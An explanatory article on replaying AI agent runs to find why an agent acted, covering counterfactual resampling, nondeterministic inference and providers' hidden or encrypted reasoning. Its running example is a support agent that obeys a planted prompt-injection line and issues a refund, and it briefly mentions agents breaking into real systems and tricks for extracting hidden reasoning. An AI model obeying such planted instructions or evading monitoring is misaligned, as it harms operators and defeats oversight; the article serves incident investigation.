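# Replaying an AI agent's run when its reasoning, instructions or environment are missing

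## What does it take to replay an agent's run?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. It can search the web, run code, query a database or send a message, then read the result and go on to the next step without a person approving each one. When an agent does something nobody wanted, such as paying a refund it should have refused, its log usually shows what it did but not why. An investigator can look for the reason with a replay, which puts the logged context of the run back into the same model to see what the model does. In a counterfactual replay, the investigator first changes one element of that context, such as a sentence in a customer's message. If the model then takes the action less often, the sentence contributed to the action.

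The alternative to replaying a run is to read the transcript and judge which step was decisive. Language models do this poorly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs.

### The loop and its log

Shah illustrates the parts with an example in which a customer writes to a support agent about an order. The message contains a planted line telling the agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, concludes that a refund is due, pays it and sends the customer a courteous note to confirm.

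At the start of each step, the harness, the program that runs the agent, assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read. The context starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions from the operator (the business that set the agent up). It then includes descriptions of the available tools, the customer's message and everything that has happened so far. Even the operator may never see the exact text the model receives. OpenAI explains that operators using its interface submit a list of items, which OpenAI's server then converts into a prompt.

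The model then generates text, and many current models start with raw reasoning, working through the problem before they answer or act. *What Is Reasoning*, a programmer's essay, uses OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS to show that reasoning is ordinary generated text. The model emits a marker, and the serving software routes whatever follows into a separate channel. After the reasoning comes a message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "look up order A173". According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own; other software carries out the request. That software may be the operator's or, for tools such as web search, the provider's, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. The output, called the tool result, goes into the context, and the loop starts again with a longer prompt.

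A model's maximum context length limits how long the prompt can grow, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls in one turn can reach that limit, as OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out. Some harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a shorter record that the model works from afterwards.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends logging the constructed context, the model's output, the tool call and its result, and every retry, guardrail decision and update of the agent's state. This is more than a typical log holds, and it is meant to let someone trace such a run afterwards.

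| Part of the run | What a typical log keeps |
|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | In the operator's log, yes; in the user's transcript, no |
| Messages between user and agent | Full text |
| Raw reasoning | Often only a token count or a summary |
| Tool calls | Tool name and arguments |
| Tool results | The returned text, sometimes cut short |
| Environment state: the pages, files, databases and services within the agent's reach | Little beyond what the tool results happened to quote |
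| Settings | The model's name; less reliably its exact version, reasoning effort and sampling settings |

### Playback, resampling and rerunning

People use the word "replay" for procedures that differ in whether the model runs at all.

Playback steps through the recording without running the model, so it needs only the log and very little compute. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes it for debugging, incident reviews and training new staff. A more active version reruns the harness, the code around the model, with the model's stored responses to check whether it still does the same thing. This can affect live systems. *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a recorder for agent runs, describes a playback mode that replaced only the model's responses, so the replayed program sent its tool calls to the live environment. In one test it tried to open a real network connection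 to the recorded machine. Playback can establish the order of events, but not what the model would have done in a different context, because no model is running.

Resampling runs the model many times from one chosen step of the log, called the branch point. The investigator sends the model everything in the log before the action and counts how often it produces each possible action. If only the next action matters, the investigator can read the tool call without executing it, so the tools don't have to work. Resampling requires the complete context at the branch point and access to the same model. It gives an estimate of how likely the action was, given everything before it, and of which parts of the context made it likely.

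*Bridge Evidence* (2026) uses the method on search agents. It deletes one of the ten documents a search returned, keeps the earlier logged steps unchanged, and lets the agent continue, repeating this for each document and each search. The paper attributes any difference in what the agent then does to the deleted document "and to nothing else". That holds only if rerunning the agent from the unedited context would reproduce the original continuation, which isn't guaranteed when the model samples its output.

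Following the agent past its next action is harder because its new tool calls need results. Recorded results work only as long as the agent repeats the recorded calls, so *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends an explicit rule for calls that match nothing in the record. Such calls appear quickly. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and let it continue. One step later, the original and altered runs picked the same page element in only 28% of pairs.

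One workaround is to simulate the tool outputs, as Anthropic did with a Claude model when investigating incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Another is to use an environment that can be restored. For *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, whose entire state is a data structure that a program can restore. Their software re-executes every recorded action before the one to be replaced and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte. If they all match, it inserts the replacement action and lets the agent continue. A real company's systems can rarely be restored and replayed this way.

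Rerunning starts the whole task again. The investigator needs the original instructions and, ideally, the environment in its original condition, reset between attempts, but no record of the steps the agent took. A set of reruns shows how often the agent ends up in the same place. The investigator learns little about a particular moment in the logged run, because many reruns will never reach it. With resampling, a model that resumes in the middle of a bad run may misbehave partly because its earlier misbehaviour is already in the transcript, a limitation that Anthropic acknowledges in its own experiments. Rerunning avoids this problem because the model starts without that history. If the tools are live, however, the investigator can't tell from the rerun alone whether a different ending came from the agent or from a change in the environment.

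### The action as a probability

Resampling measures a quantity that is worth writing down. Let A be the action in question, here the refund. The model's behaviour at the branch point is

P(A | s, h, r, t)

where s is the system prompt together with the tool definitions, h the visible history of messages and actions, r the earlier reasoning that is still in the context, and t the tool results. Shah models a run in the same way, with each action a random draw from a policy that depends on everything the agent decides from.

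Now let h′ be the history with the planted line taken out. The counterfactual effect of that edit is the difference between the two probabilities:

Δ = P(A | s, h′, r, t) − P(A | s, h, r, t)

If the refund occurs in 80 of 100 unedited runs and 10 of 100 edited ones, the estimate of Δ is −70 percentage points, and the planted line accounts for most of the refund's likelihood at that step. The same formula applies to other edits. Shah's software can draw the action again from an unchanged context, force a different action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model from a given step onward.

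Every slot in the formula has to hold something, so leaving a piece out means assuming a value for it, usually one that nobody would have chosen deliberately. If the investigator lacks the reasoning and sends the context without it, the result is P(A | s, h, r = nothing, t), which describes the behaviour of a model that reached this step with no earlier thinking to go on. Leaving the system prompt blank means assuming that the operator gave no instructions, and using a search result fetched today means assuming that the page hasn't changed since the run.

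Averaging over the possibilities is more defensible:

P(A | s, h, t) = Σ P(r | s, h, t) · P(A | s, h, r, t), summed over all possible r

This is the action's average rate across all the reasoning the model might have written, so it measures the agent's general tendencies. But the logged run had one particular r, possibly an unusual one, and the action's probability given that r can be far from the average.

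Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's actual reasoning had already concluded that the customer was owed a refund. If the replay includes that reasoning, the model issues the refund 95% of the time with the planted line and 90% of the time after the investigator deletes it, so Δ is −5 points. If the replay omits the reasoning, the rates might be 40% and 5%, so Δ would be −35 points. The investigator would then report that the refund at this step depended on the planted line, when it depended on a conclusion the model had already written down. The line may well have produced that conclusion, but at an earlier step. Omitting the reasoning would leave Δ unchanged only if it moved both rates by the same amount, and nothing ensures that it does.

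Tracing the final outcome to a particular step is harder than tracing the next action, because redrawing an early step also redraws every random step after it. An irrelevant early step will therefore seem to matter, since the run gets another chance at the step that did. Shah's remedy is to look for the latest step at which a fresh draw still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. He calls this the point of commitment, after which the outcome is settled. In the refund example, it is the decision to refund, one step before the call that issued the money.

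Editing one step at a time also mishandles failures that need two mistakes together. Correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible, and their measured effects add up to roughly twice the actual harm. Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the other steps. On an artificial three-step model in which two steps jointly caused the failure, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step roughly zero, close to the correct total of 0.91. This shows that the estimator works when the causes are known and simple, but not yet whether it works on messy real runs.

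### Why a faithful replay gives a spread of outputs

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the decoder draws less likely tokens. In a toy example with four candidate tokens, Hydari and Iqbal show that the most likely token is drawn 87% of the time at temperature 0.5, 64% at temperature 1 and 45% at temperature 2. In a chatbot the draw may change only the wording, but in an agent a few different tokens can turn a request to look up an order into a request to escalate the case to a human, and the rest of the run depends on which request the agent made.

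So a faithful replay reproduces a distribution of outcomes. If the refund had a 30% chance at the branch point, it should occur in about 30 of 100 perfect replays, and you can't judge the quality of the log from a single replay that ends differently.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model always pick the most probable token, but on shared servers its output can still vary. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of adding matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size, which changes with load, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this in September 2025 as the main reason hosted models vary at temperature zero. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about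 Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd they diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The rounding differences are tiny, and most of the time they change nothing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found them negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Close calls fall in that middle range, including those an investigator may most want to understand. A single changed token can also change the text that follows. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared outputs generated alone with outputs generated while the system was handling other requests. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none in a row matched after it.

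Engineers have spent the past year removing this source of variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant chip routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical, but a test job slowed from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34% and added a seed for each request, which makes the random draws repeatable at higher temperatures too. Gond and colleagues generate text the fast way, recheck it under a fixed order of addition and roll back any mismatch, so only requests that need exact repetition require the extra work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes repeatable routines built in from training onward with minimal overhead. For the most recent system, *Detent* (2026),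 Xin, Feng and colleagues report 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes that serving engines already offer. They also found that changing only the load on an ordinary server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) instead leaves the variation in place and records its cause. With the same chip model, software, number format and batch size, standard engines gave outputs identical to the last bit, except for a few compressed models whose routines add numbers in an unpredictable order even under the same conditions. Batch size is the only one of these conditions that changes from moment to moment, and logging it takes one extra integer per pass through the model.

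This helps investigators who control the server or whose provider enables it. For them, a bit-exact repeat is strong evidence that the context and settings are complete. They still need to resample, because Δ is a difference between two rates. If a seed produces a refund in the original context and a lookup in the edited one, that is only one draw from each. Investigators using a hosted model can take an easier precaution by alternating edited and unedited runs, so that the server's load affects both alike.

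### How many runs are enough

With n runs in each arm and true rates p and q, the 95% margin on the estimated difference is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n )

When both rates are near 50%, where the margin of error is widest, 100 runs per arm give a 95% margin on their difference of 1.96 × √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 14 percentage points. An observed drop from 55% to 45% is therefore compatible with no effect. Halving the margin always takes four times the runs, so getting it down to about 7 points takes 400 per arm. The extra runs use a lot of compute when the branch point is at the end of a very long transcript.

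The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, so rare actions need a different method. An action that never appears in 100 runs may still have a true rate of up to about 3%. Shah reports each rate with a Wilson interval, which is more reliable at these extremes.

A sensible investigator uses the first batch of runs to see how often the model repeats the logged action when the context is unedited. This reproduction check also supplies the baseline for Δ. Canale and Soulis include a version of it in their scoring. They compare each corrected action with a placebo, in which the agent's original action goes through the same restore-and-continue procedure, so that the correction isn't credited with recoveries that would have happened anyway. Only 103 of 143 candidate runs were stable enough to keep. The study uses just five continuations per arm, far too few to settle any single case, and relies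 on averaging over 62 failed runs, which someone investigating one incident can't do.

The margin covers only sampling error. Ten thousand runs with the wrong system prompt would make the margin very small, but they would still estimate the probability under that prompt rather than the original one.

### The model itself, and its settings

The formula also assumes that P belongs to the model that acted. *NovaFabric* (2026), a second paper on the same run recorder, says "Hosted models drift" and treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. A provider may put a new version behind an unchanged model name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) mentions that OpenAI returns a system fingerprint with its responses to help customers notice such changes. The fingerprint is useful only if someone logged it during the original run.

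Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, also has to match. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists levels from "none" to "xhigh" for GPT-5.5, and defaults differ between models, so a replay based on a log that omits the setting could use the wrong one. *What Is Reasoning* shows that in GPT-OSS the effort level is a line in the system prompt, so changing it changes the context. Tool definitions have to match too, even for tools the agent never used, because an option to escalate a case to a human, for example, changes the choice the model faces.

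Once a provider withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can measure P any more, however complete the log, though playback still works. Using the successor model instead is one of Shah's edits, the model swap, and it measures how a different model behaves in the old context. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* recommends giving a new model the recorded tool outputs of past investigations to see whether it reaches the same verdicts. That helps a business decide whether to upgrade, but it is weak evidence about why the old model acted as it did. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can still run it, with some numerical differences if the hardware or software has changed.

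Even when the right model is still in service, three parts of the context are often missing. The first is the raw reasoning, which many providers withhold, returning only a summary or an encrypted block that the customer can send back but not read. The second is the operator's system prompt, which is never shown to the user or to a journalist or regulator working from the user's transcript. The third is the original environment, which changes over time, so a search repeated weeks later returns different pages and a database query returns different rows. When Anthropic replayed its 2026 incidents, it had its models' reasoning and the original prompts but still had to simulate tool outputs. Whether a gap spoils the result depends on how much Δ changes when the investigator fills the gap differently. The investigator can sometimes test this.

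## What do providers return in place of the model's reasoning?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't let customers read the raw reasoning of their hosted models. The log of an agent built on one of these models instead contains a count of the reasoning tokens, a summary, an encrypted block, or some combination of them. Which of these it contains depends on the model and on settings in the original request, and several defaults changed during 2026. In the formula from the previous section, r is the earlier reasoning still in the context, and these substitutes determine how much of r is available to an investigator.

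### Counts, summaries and encrypted blocks

OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens the model used for each response, from a few hundred to tens of thousands. An investigator can use this count to estimate how much text is missing, but not what it contained. Customers can also request a summary of the reasoning. In OpenAI's example, the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the summary is four first-person sentences about whether to add a hint of the city's charm to the answer. A summarizer wrote them from text the customer never sees, though they read like the reasoning itself. OpenAI can also return the raw reasoning in an encrypted block, which it calls an encrypted reasoning item.

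Anthropic's format combines the two. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a thinking block, returned for each stretch of reasoning, with one field for readable text and another called the signature. The signature contains the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the server decrypts to rebuild the model's context. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the text field holds a summary by default. From Opus 4.7 on, including the whole Claude 5 generation, it is empty unless the customer asks for a summary. A different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original reasoning in readable form. When Anthropic's safety systems redact part of the reasoning, the customer gets a separate kind of block with encrypted data and no text.

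Some of the newer Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls. These are short notes for the person watching about what the agent has found and what it will do next. By default, the log contains an empty field in place of each note, and on request it contains only a summary. The model still receives the full note when the customer sends the block back. Most people would count these notes as part of the visible conversation, so part of h, the visible history, can be missing along with r.

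Google attaches an encrypted thought signature to parts of the response, such as a tool call. Google's *Thought signatures* compares it to a "save state" from which the model resumes its reasoning when the tool result arrives. If the model calls several tools at once, only the first call carries a signature. According to Google, customers using Gemini 3 or later can switch off the readable thought summaries but not the signatures. Google's *Gemini 正在思考* ("Gemini is thinking") warns that simple requests may produce a signature and no summary, so a missing summary doesn't show that the customer switched summaries off.

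| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | Summary, on request | Summary, on request from Claude Opus 4.7 on | Summary, depending on a setting |
| Encrypted copy | Reasoning item, by default when storage is off | Signature in each thinking block | Thought signature |
| Reasoning from earlier user turns | Kept by default with GPT-5.6, dropped by default with older models | Kept from Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 5.5 on, and with all Fable and Mythos models | Kept from Gemini 3.5 Flash on |
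| Reasoning after an edit to the earlier context | Dropped, from GPT-6.2 on | Error on the newest models, or dropped if the customer chooses | Dropped without an error |

### One tool call, field by field

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, what the weather is like in Paris today. The request contains the question and the definition of one tool, which returns the current temperature at a given latitude and longitude.

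The response contains a reasoning item and a function call, OpenAI's term for a tool call. The customer's software looks up the temperature and adds the result to the list of items under the function call's ID. It then sends back the whole list, including the reasoning item, and the model answers that it is 16.3°C in Paris.

| Field | What the example log holds | What the customer had to do in advance |
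|---|---|---|
| ID of the reasoning item | A string starting with "rs_" | Nothing |
| Summary | An empty list | Ask for it in the request |
| Encrypted content | Nothing with storage on, a long block with storage off | Ask for it, until the default changed in 2026 |
| Name and arguments of the function call | The weather tool, with latitude 48.8566 and longitude 2.3522 | Nothing |
| Function call output | The temperature | Log it, since the customer's own software produced it |
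| Reasoning token count | A number | Nothing |

The guide also gives token counts for an even simpler request, in which the user asks for a joke. Reasoning made up 128 of the response's 148 output tokens, so the customer paid mostly for text that never reached the log. The missing reasoning matters little for a weather lookup, but an agent that paid out a refund would leave the same kind of trace: an ID with an empty summary, followed by a tool call containing the amount.

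An investigator can get a summary of the original run's reasoning only if summaries were turned on during that run. Turning them on for a replay produces a summary of the replay's reasoning. The encrypted block could once be missing for the same reason. In the version of its guide written for GPT-5.5, OpenAI told customers who had switched storage off to request the encrypted content explicitly with every call. The current version says it is returned by default whenever storage is off. If such a customer didn't know about the setting, their older logs contain reasoning IDs but no encrypted content.

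The reasoning effort field can also be misleading. On GPT-6 and later models, a customer can change the effort mid-conversation by inserting an update into the list of items, but OpenAI notes that the response still reports the effort set in the original request. An investigator who copies "low" from the response may therefore be replaying a step that the agent took at "high". To find out, they would have to search the item list for updates.

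What a provider returns also depends on the interface. The exchange above uses OpenAI's newer Responses interface, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra can call tools only through it. Two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, can also call tools through the older Chat Completions interface, but only with reasoning effort set to "none". The log of an agent that calls tools this way contains no reasoning because the model did none, so the investigator has none to recover.

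### Which reasoning the model actually read

An encrypted block in the log doesn't prove that the model read it at a later step. The rules depend on the turn, which runs from a user's message to the agent's final answer and can include many tool calls.

Within a turn, customers are supposed to send the reasoning back with every tool result. Anthropic requires it, and Google's Gemini 3 models reject a request if a required signature is missing. In OpenAI's test on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, including the reasoning items improved results by about 3% with the same prompt and setup. This average over many tasks doesn't show how much any single action depended on the reasoning.

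With older models, the server removes the reasoning from earlier turns when the user sends a new message, even if the customer sends that reasoning back. This helps an investigator if the agent took the disputed action in its first step after a user's message. The context contained no earlier reasoning at that point, so none is missing from the replay, and the model will write new reasoning each time. With models that keep earlier reasoning, the same step could depend on something the model wrote hours before.

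Customers can override these defaults. OpenAI has a setting for whether earlier turns' reasoning stays in the context, and each response includes the mode the server used. An operator who logged the whole response, and not just the text, can look up which mode applied.

OpenAI's servers also discard reasoning when the customer moves to another model family, a less capable model in the same family, or another organisation's account. From GPT-6.2 on, they do the same when the end user's identifier changes or someone has edited the context before the reasoning. OpenAI's response lists what was removed and why. Anthropic lets a model read reasoning blocks from only some other models and drops the rest. Google leaves out reasoning that doesn't match the conversation, system prompt, tools, model or project, and the request still succeeds with no sign that anything was removed. A counterfactual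 replay edits the context by definition, so these checks affect whether encrypted blocks are useful in one.

### How long the reasoning remains available

If storage is on, OpenAI's server keeps the reasoning, and the operator only has to log the response's ID. Stored responses last 30 days by default, according to OpenAI's *Conversation state*. During that time the customer can retrieve the response or continue from it. If the customer continues from it, the server puts the reasoning back into the context without showing it to anyone. Responses attached to a conversation object, a more permanent record that the customer has to create, have no 30-day limit. If an operator learns of an incident from a complaint two months later, the reasoning will still be stored only if the agent used a conversation object.

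With storage off, the encrypted block exists only on the customer's side. OpenAI says it decrypts the block in memory for the next response, then discards it without writing it to disk. If the customer's software didn't save the block when it arrived, it can't be retrieved later.

The IDs outlast the reasoning they refer to. Software that saves sessions locally and resends them later can refer to reasoning that is no longer on the server, and the request then fails with a "not found" error, as the programmer Oxygen56 reported in *fix* (2026), a proposed change to an OpenAI code repository. The change would remove the IDs before sending, which avoids the error but doesn't restore the reasoning.

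Google's signatures never expire, so an old log remains usable for as long as the model accepts it. They also have no maximum length, so logging systems that cut off long strings can damage them. Google warns customers not to shorten, split or merge signatures, because a damaged one causes an error.

According to Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking*, thinking blocks from Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. If an investigator sends a complete log from any other account, the server drops the blocks and the model answers without them.

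### Compaction into an unreadable item

When compaction replaces the earlier part of a long run with a shorter record, the run loses other content as well as its reasoning. OpenAI's server can do this automatically when the context passes a size the customer chooses (200,000 tokens in OpenAI's example). It returns an encrypted compaction item that carries forward the important parts of the run in fewer tokens. OpenAI describes this item as "not intended to be human-interpretable".

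The encrypted item can contain the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Some earlier items, such as the user's messages, can stay readable beside it. Automatic compaction also saves in it the definitions of any tools the operator added during the run, so the list of actions available to the agent may be partly hidden too.

OpenAI tells customers who manage their own history that they can make requests smaller by dropping everything before the latest compaction item. A customer whose only log is the list of items it sends would then lose the readable record of the run up to that item.

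Replaying from the full transcript can mislead, because the transcript contains more than the agent had after compaction. Suppose a support agent read a rule against refunds over $500, went through a compaction and then refunded $800. If the compaction left the rule out, a replay from the full transcript puts it back, and the investigator may conclude that the model would normally have refused. The correct context for the replay is the compaction item and whatever else was kept with it, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the compaction item contains the rule.

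Other software leaves a summary that people can read. OpenClaw, a program for running agents, replaces old turns with its own written summary. The model worked from this text, so an investigator can put it into a replay, check it for the refund rule, or delete a sentence and see what changes. But the model loses its earlier reasoning. Anthropic ties each signature to the text before it, and the summary changes that text, so OpenClaw removes the old signatures to prevent Anthropic's server from rejecting the request. Anthropic now offers compaction as a service, which summarises the older turns and can keep the most recent ones word for word. It recommends this service over the customer's own version.

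### Reasoning lost during the original run

Providers rely on the customer's software to send encrypted reasoning back, and the software sometimes fails to. In LangChain.js, a library for building agents, a bug in streaming mode silently dropped the encrypted content but kept the reasoning item's ID. The affected program had storage switched off and had correctly requested the encrypted content, but its next request had no reasoning to send back.

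Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has had similar trouble when customers connect it to a model through their own accounts. A reply in the forum thread *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed in BYOK* calls the return of encrypted reasoning in that setup "currently unreliable". Even a block that the customer's system returned correctly may go unused, and continuity between turns can break.

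Software sometimes drops reasoning on purpose, as OpenClaw does with OpenAI reasoning after a switch to a different model. A switch can also happen without the operator's code requesting it. According to Anthropic's technical guide *Preserved thinking*, when a model refuses a request and a fallback model takes over, the fallback can't read the first model's thinking and answers without it. If a customer turns thinking on or off in the middle of a turn, the server disables thinking for that request without returning an error.

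Google documents a way to bypass its signature check. If a tool call has no signature, perhaps because another model made it, the customer can put "skip_thought_signature_validator" in the signature field. Google calls this a last resort that hurts the model's performance. If that string appears in a log, the model had no saved reasoning for that call.

In all these cases the agent acted without the reasoning, so a faithful replay should leave it out too. Leaving it out is the opposite of the usual advice to fill every gap, but an investigator who restores the missing block would be testing an agent that has earlier reasoning the real one lacked. To find out whether the agent had the reasoning, the investigator needs the requests that the software sent, because a log of the model's responses will show an intact block either way.

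### Why providers withhold it

The reason Anthropic and OpenAI now give most prominently for hiding reasoning is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reasoning is especially valuable for this because it shows how the stronger model reaches its answers. Anthropic describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and warns that the resulting models can gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Encryption alone didn't stop these campaigns, because someone who rewrote earlier parts of a conversation could induce Claude to print the hidden reasoning in plain text.

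That is why Anthropic's newest models check that everything before a thinking block is unchanged. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier context has legitimate uses. Users can't rely on asking the model directly instead, because several recent Claude models may refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer.

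Privacy is another reason to tie blocks to an account. Reasoning can contain private information that isn't visible in the transcript, and without this restriction a leaked transcript could expose that information to a stranger.

OpenAI has also cited safety. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, its advice for people who run its open-weight models, OpenAI warns that raw reasoning may include harmful content or reveal rules from the operator's instructions. An investigator who lacks the system prompt could recover some of its rules from reasoning that quotes them, but not if the provider hides that reasoning.

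A less obvious argument for withholding raw reasoning is that showing it could make models harder to monitor. OpenAI uses its models' reasoning to watch for misbehaviour and has worked to keep that possible. If customers could read the raw text, the company would have a reason to train it to be polite and presentable, and a model trained that way might stop writing down the thoughts that a monitor needs to catch. This is a good argument against showing every user raw reasoning, but a weaker one against giving an investigator the reasoning from one run that has already gone wrong. The distillation argument is also weaker in that case, because it concerns large-scale extraction.

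Developers object mainly that they can't account for what their own agents did. In *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking*, McCanna describes opening the session logs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to inspect its reasoning and finding a thinking block with a 600-character signature but no text. McCanna calls this "worth knowing before you promise anyone an audit trail" and adds that the version a user can display on screen is only a summary.

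*Fable 5 as an agent*, a June 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, goes further, complaining that any text Claude Fable 5 writes in the middle of a turn can reach the developer as a summary written by the server. Only the text that ends the turn is sure to be the model's own words. According to the post, Amazon's documentation describes this behaviour but Anthropic's does not. Anthropic's current guide does describe it, under "progress updates", but developers still can't be sure of receiving the model's original text from the middle of a turn.

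Withholding raw reasoning is also fairly recent. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy instead. An old enough log may therefore contain the raw reasoning.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own server can log everything it generates, including the reasoning. OpenAI allows this access to the reasoning of its gpt-oss models and says it is for analysis and safety research. According to a post in *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the format for reasoning items has a field for gpt-oss's unencrypted reasoning, next to the fields for a summary and for encrypted content.

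When a provider returns the raw text, r is an ordinary part of the context. The investigator can read the step where the agent decided on the refund, include it in the replay word for word, or delete one sentence of it and resample. OpenAI advises against showing the text to end users, but an operator can still keep it in a private log.

The log has to record the model's input as well as its output. OpenAI describes gpt-oss's reasoning as crucial for tool calling because the model can call tools in the middle of it, so a server that discards the reasoning too early changes how the agent behaves. Software that serves these models has had bugs that removed reasoning from earlier turns. An operator can check for this by saving the prompt at each step, after the server has assembled it.

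## Can hidden reasoning be recovered, or replayed unread?

A replay needs the model's earlier reasoning as input, but the investigator doesn't have to read it, because the provider's server can decrypt the reasoning block for the model.

Outsiders have also tried to recover hidden reasoning, with mixed success. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered it from Claude models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since tightened their checks. *RECAST* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried three published recovery methods on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and none of them recovered anything. Those tests used a chat interface that doesn't return encrypted blocks, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's own interface. *RECAST* instead reconstructs a line of reasoning without access to the hidden text. Even a plausible reconstruction can't replace r, the reasoning in the logged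 run, because many lines of reasoning could have led to the same visible steps.

Investigators outside the company therefore need a substitute for r. They can send the encrypted block back unread, insert the provider's summary, or let the model generate new reasoning.

### Sending the encrypted block back

This is the best substitute when it works, because the model gets exactly the reasoning it had in the original run. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes the cryptographer Matthew Green's May 2026 tests of how servers handle the blocks.

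OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers both rejected any block that Green had altered. They accepted unaltered blocks later in the same session, in new sessions and in different accounts. OpenAI's server also accepted blocks from a different model, while Anthropic's was more selective. Green concluded that each company was probably encrypting every customer's reasoning with a single key. An incident report from LiteLLM, a program that distributes requests among several model accounts, conflicts with this. It says that only the organisation that produced an encrypted item could decrypt it, and that requests failed when LiteLLM sent an item to a different organisation. Green and LiteLLM may have been using different services.

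Most of the replayed blocks had no visible effect. In one case, GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number, and Green sent that block to a new session in another account. The number appeared unprompted in the new answer, so the model had clearly read the block. The other replays are harder to interpret, because a server can accept a block without the model using it, and a model can use a block without revealing what it contains. When Green had told a model to keep something to itself, it mostly kept doing so after the block moved to a new session.

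OpenAI told Green that it couldn't reproduce the results, and Anthropic saw no security problem in them. Both companies now restrict the reuse of reasoning blocks in other accounts, but blocks from some Claude models, such as Opus 5.5, can still work there if nothing before them has changed. Even then, Anthropic may leave out blocks from an account that is "no longer in good standing". If it suspends an operator's account after an incident, an investigator using another account may be unable to use the reasoning.

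An investigator can check whether a block got through. Both providers can list the reasoning they dropped in the response. Anthropic also charges for earlier reasoning only if the model receives it, so the input token count should rise when a block gets through. Neither check shows that the reasoning affected the action. To measure that, the investigator has to resample from the unedited branch point with and without the blocks and compare the rates:

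P(A | s, h, r, t) − P(A | s, h, r = nothing, t)

OpenAI's context setting makes this comparison easy for reasoning from earlier turns. With "current_turn", the earlier reasoning items stay in the request but the model doesn't receive them, so runs with and without the reasoning can send the same list. If the agent issues a refund in 80 of 100 runs with the reasoning and 45 of 100 without it, the reasoning clearly affects that action. If the rates are equal, the reasoning made little difference to the action, whether or not the model read it.

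On the Claude models that check the preceding context, a block can also help verify the rest of the log. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* describes one error for a damaged signature and another for a changed conversation. The second error can identify what changed, such as the system prompt, the tools list or a particular message. A block that passes this check is good evidence that the system prompt, tools and messages before it match the original. An operator piecing a run together from several partial logs could use the check to test the reconstruction.

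### Inserting the summary

A summary is hard to put where the original reasoning was. Anthropic ignores any text that a customer adds to the empty text field of a thinking block, and recent Claude models reject requests in which the customer has written the start of the model's reply. The summary therefore has to go in as an ordinary message, which the model reads as either its own message to the user or the user's message to it. In the original run, the model never received the summary, which went only to the customer. With an open-weight model, the investigator can at least put the text in the reasoning channel.

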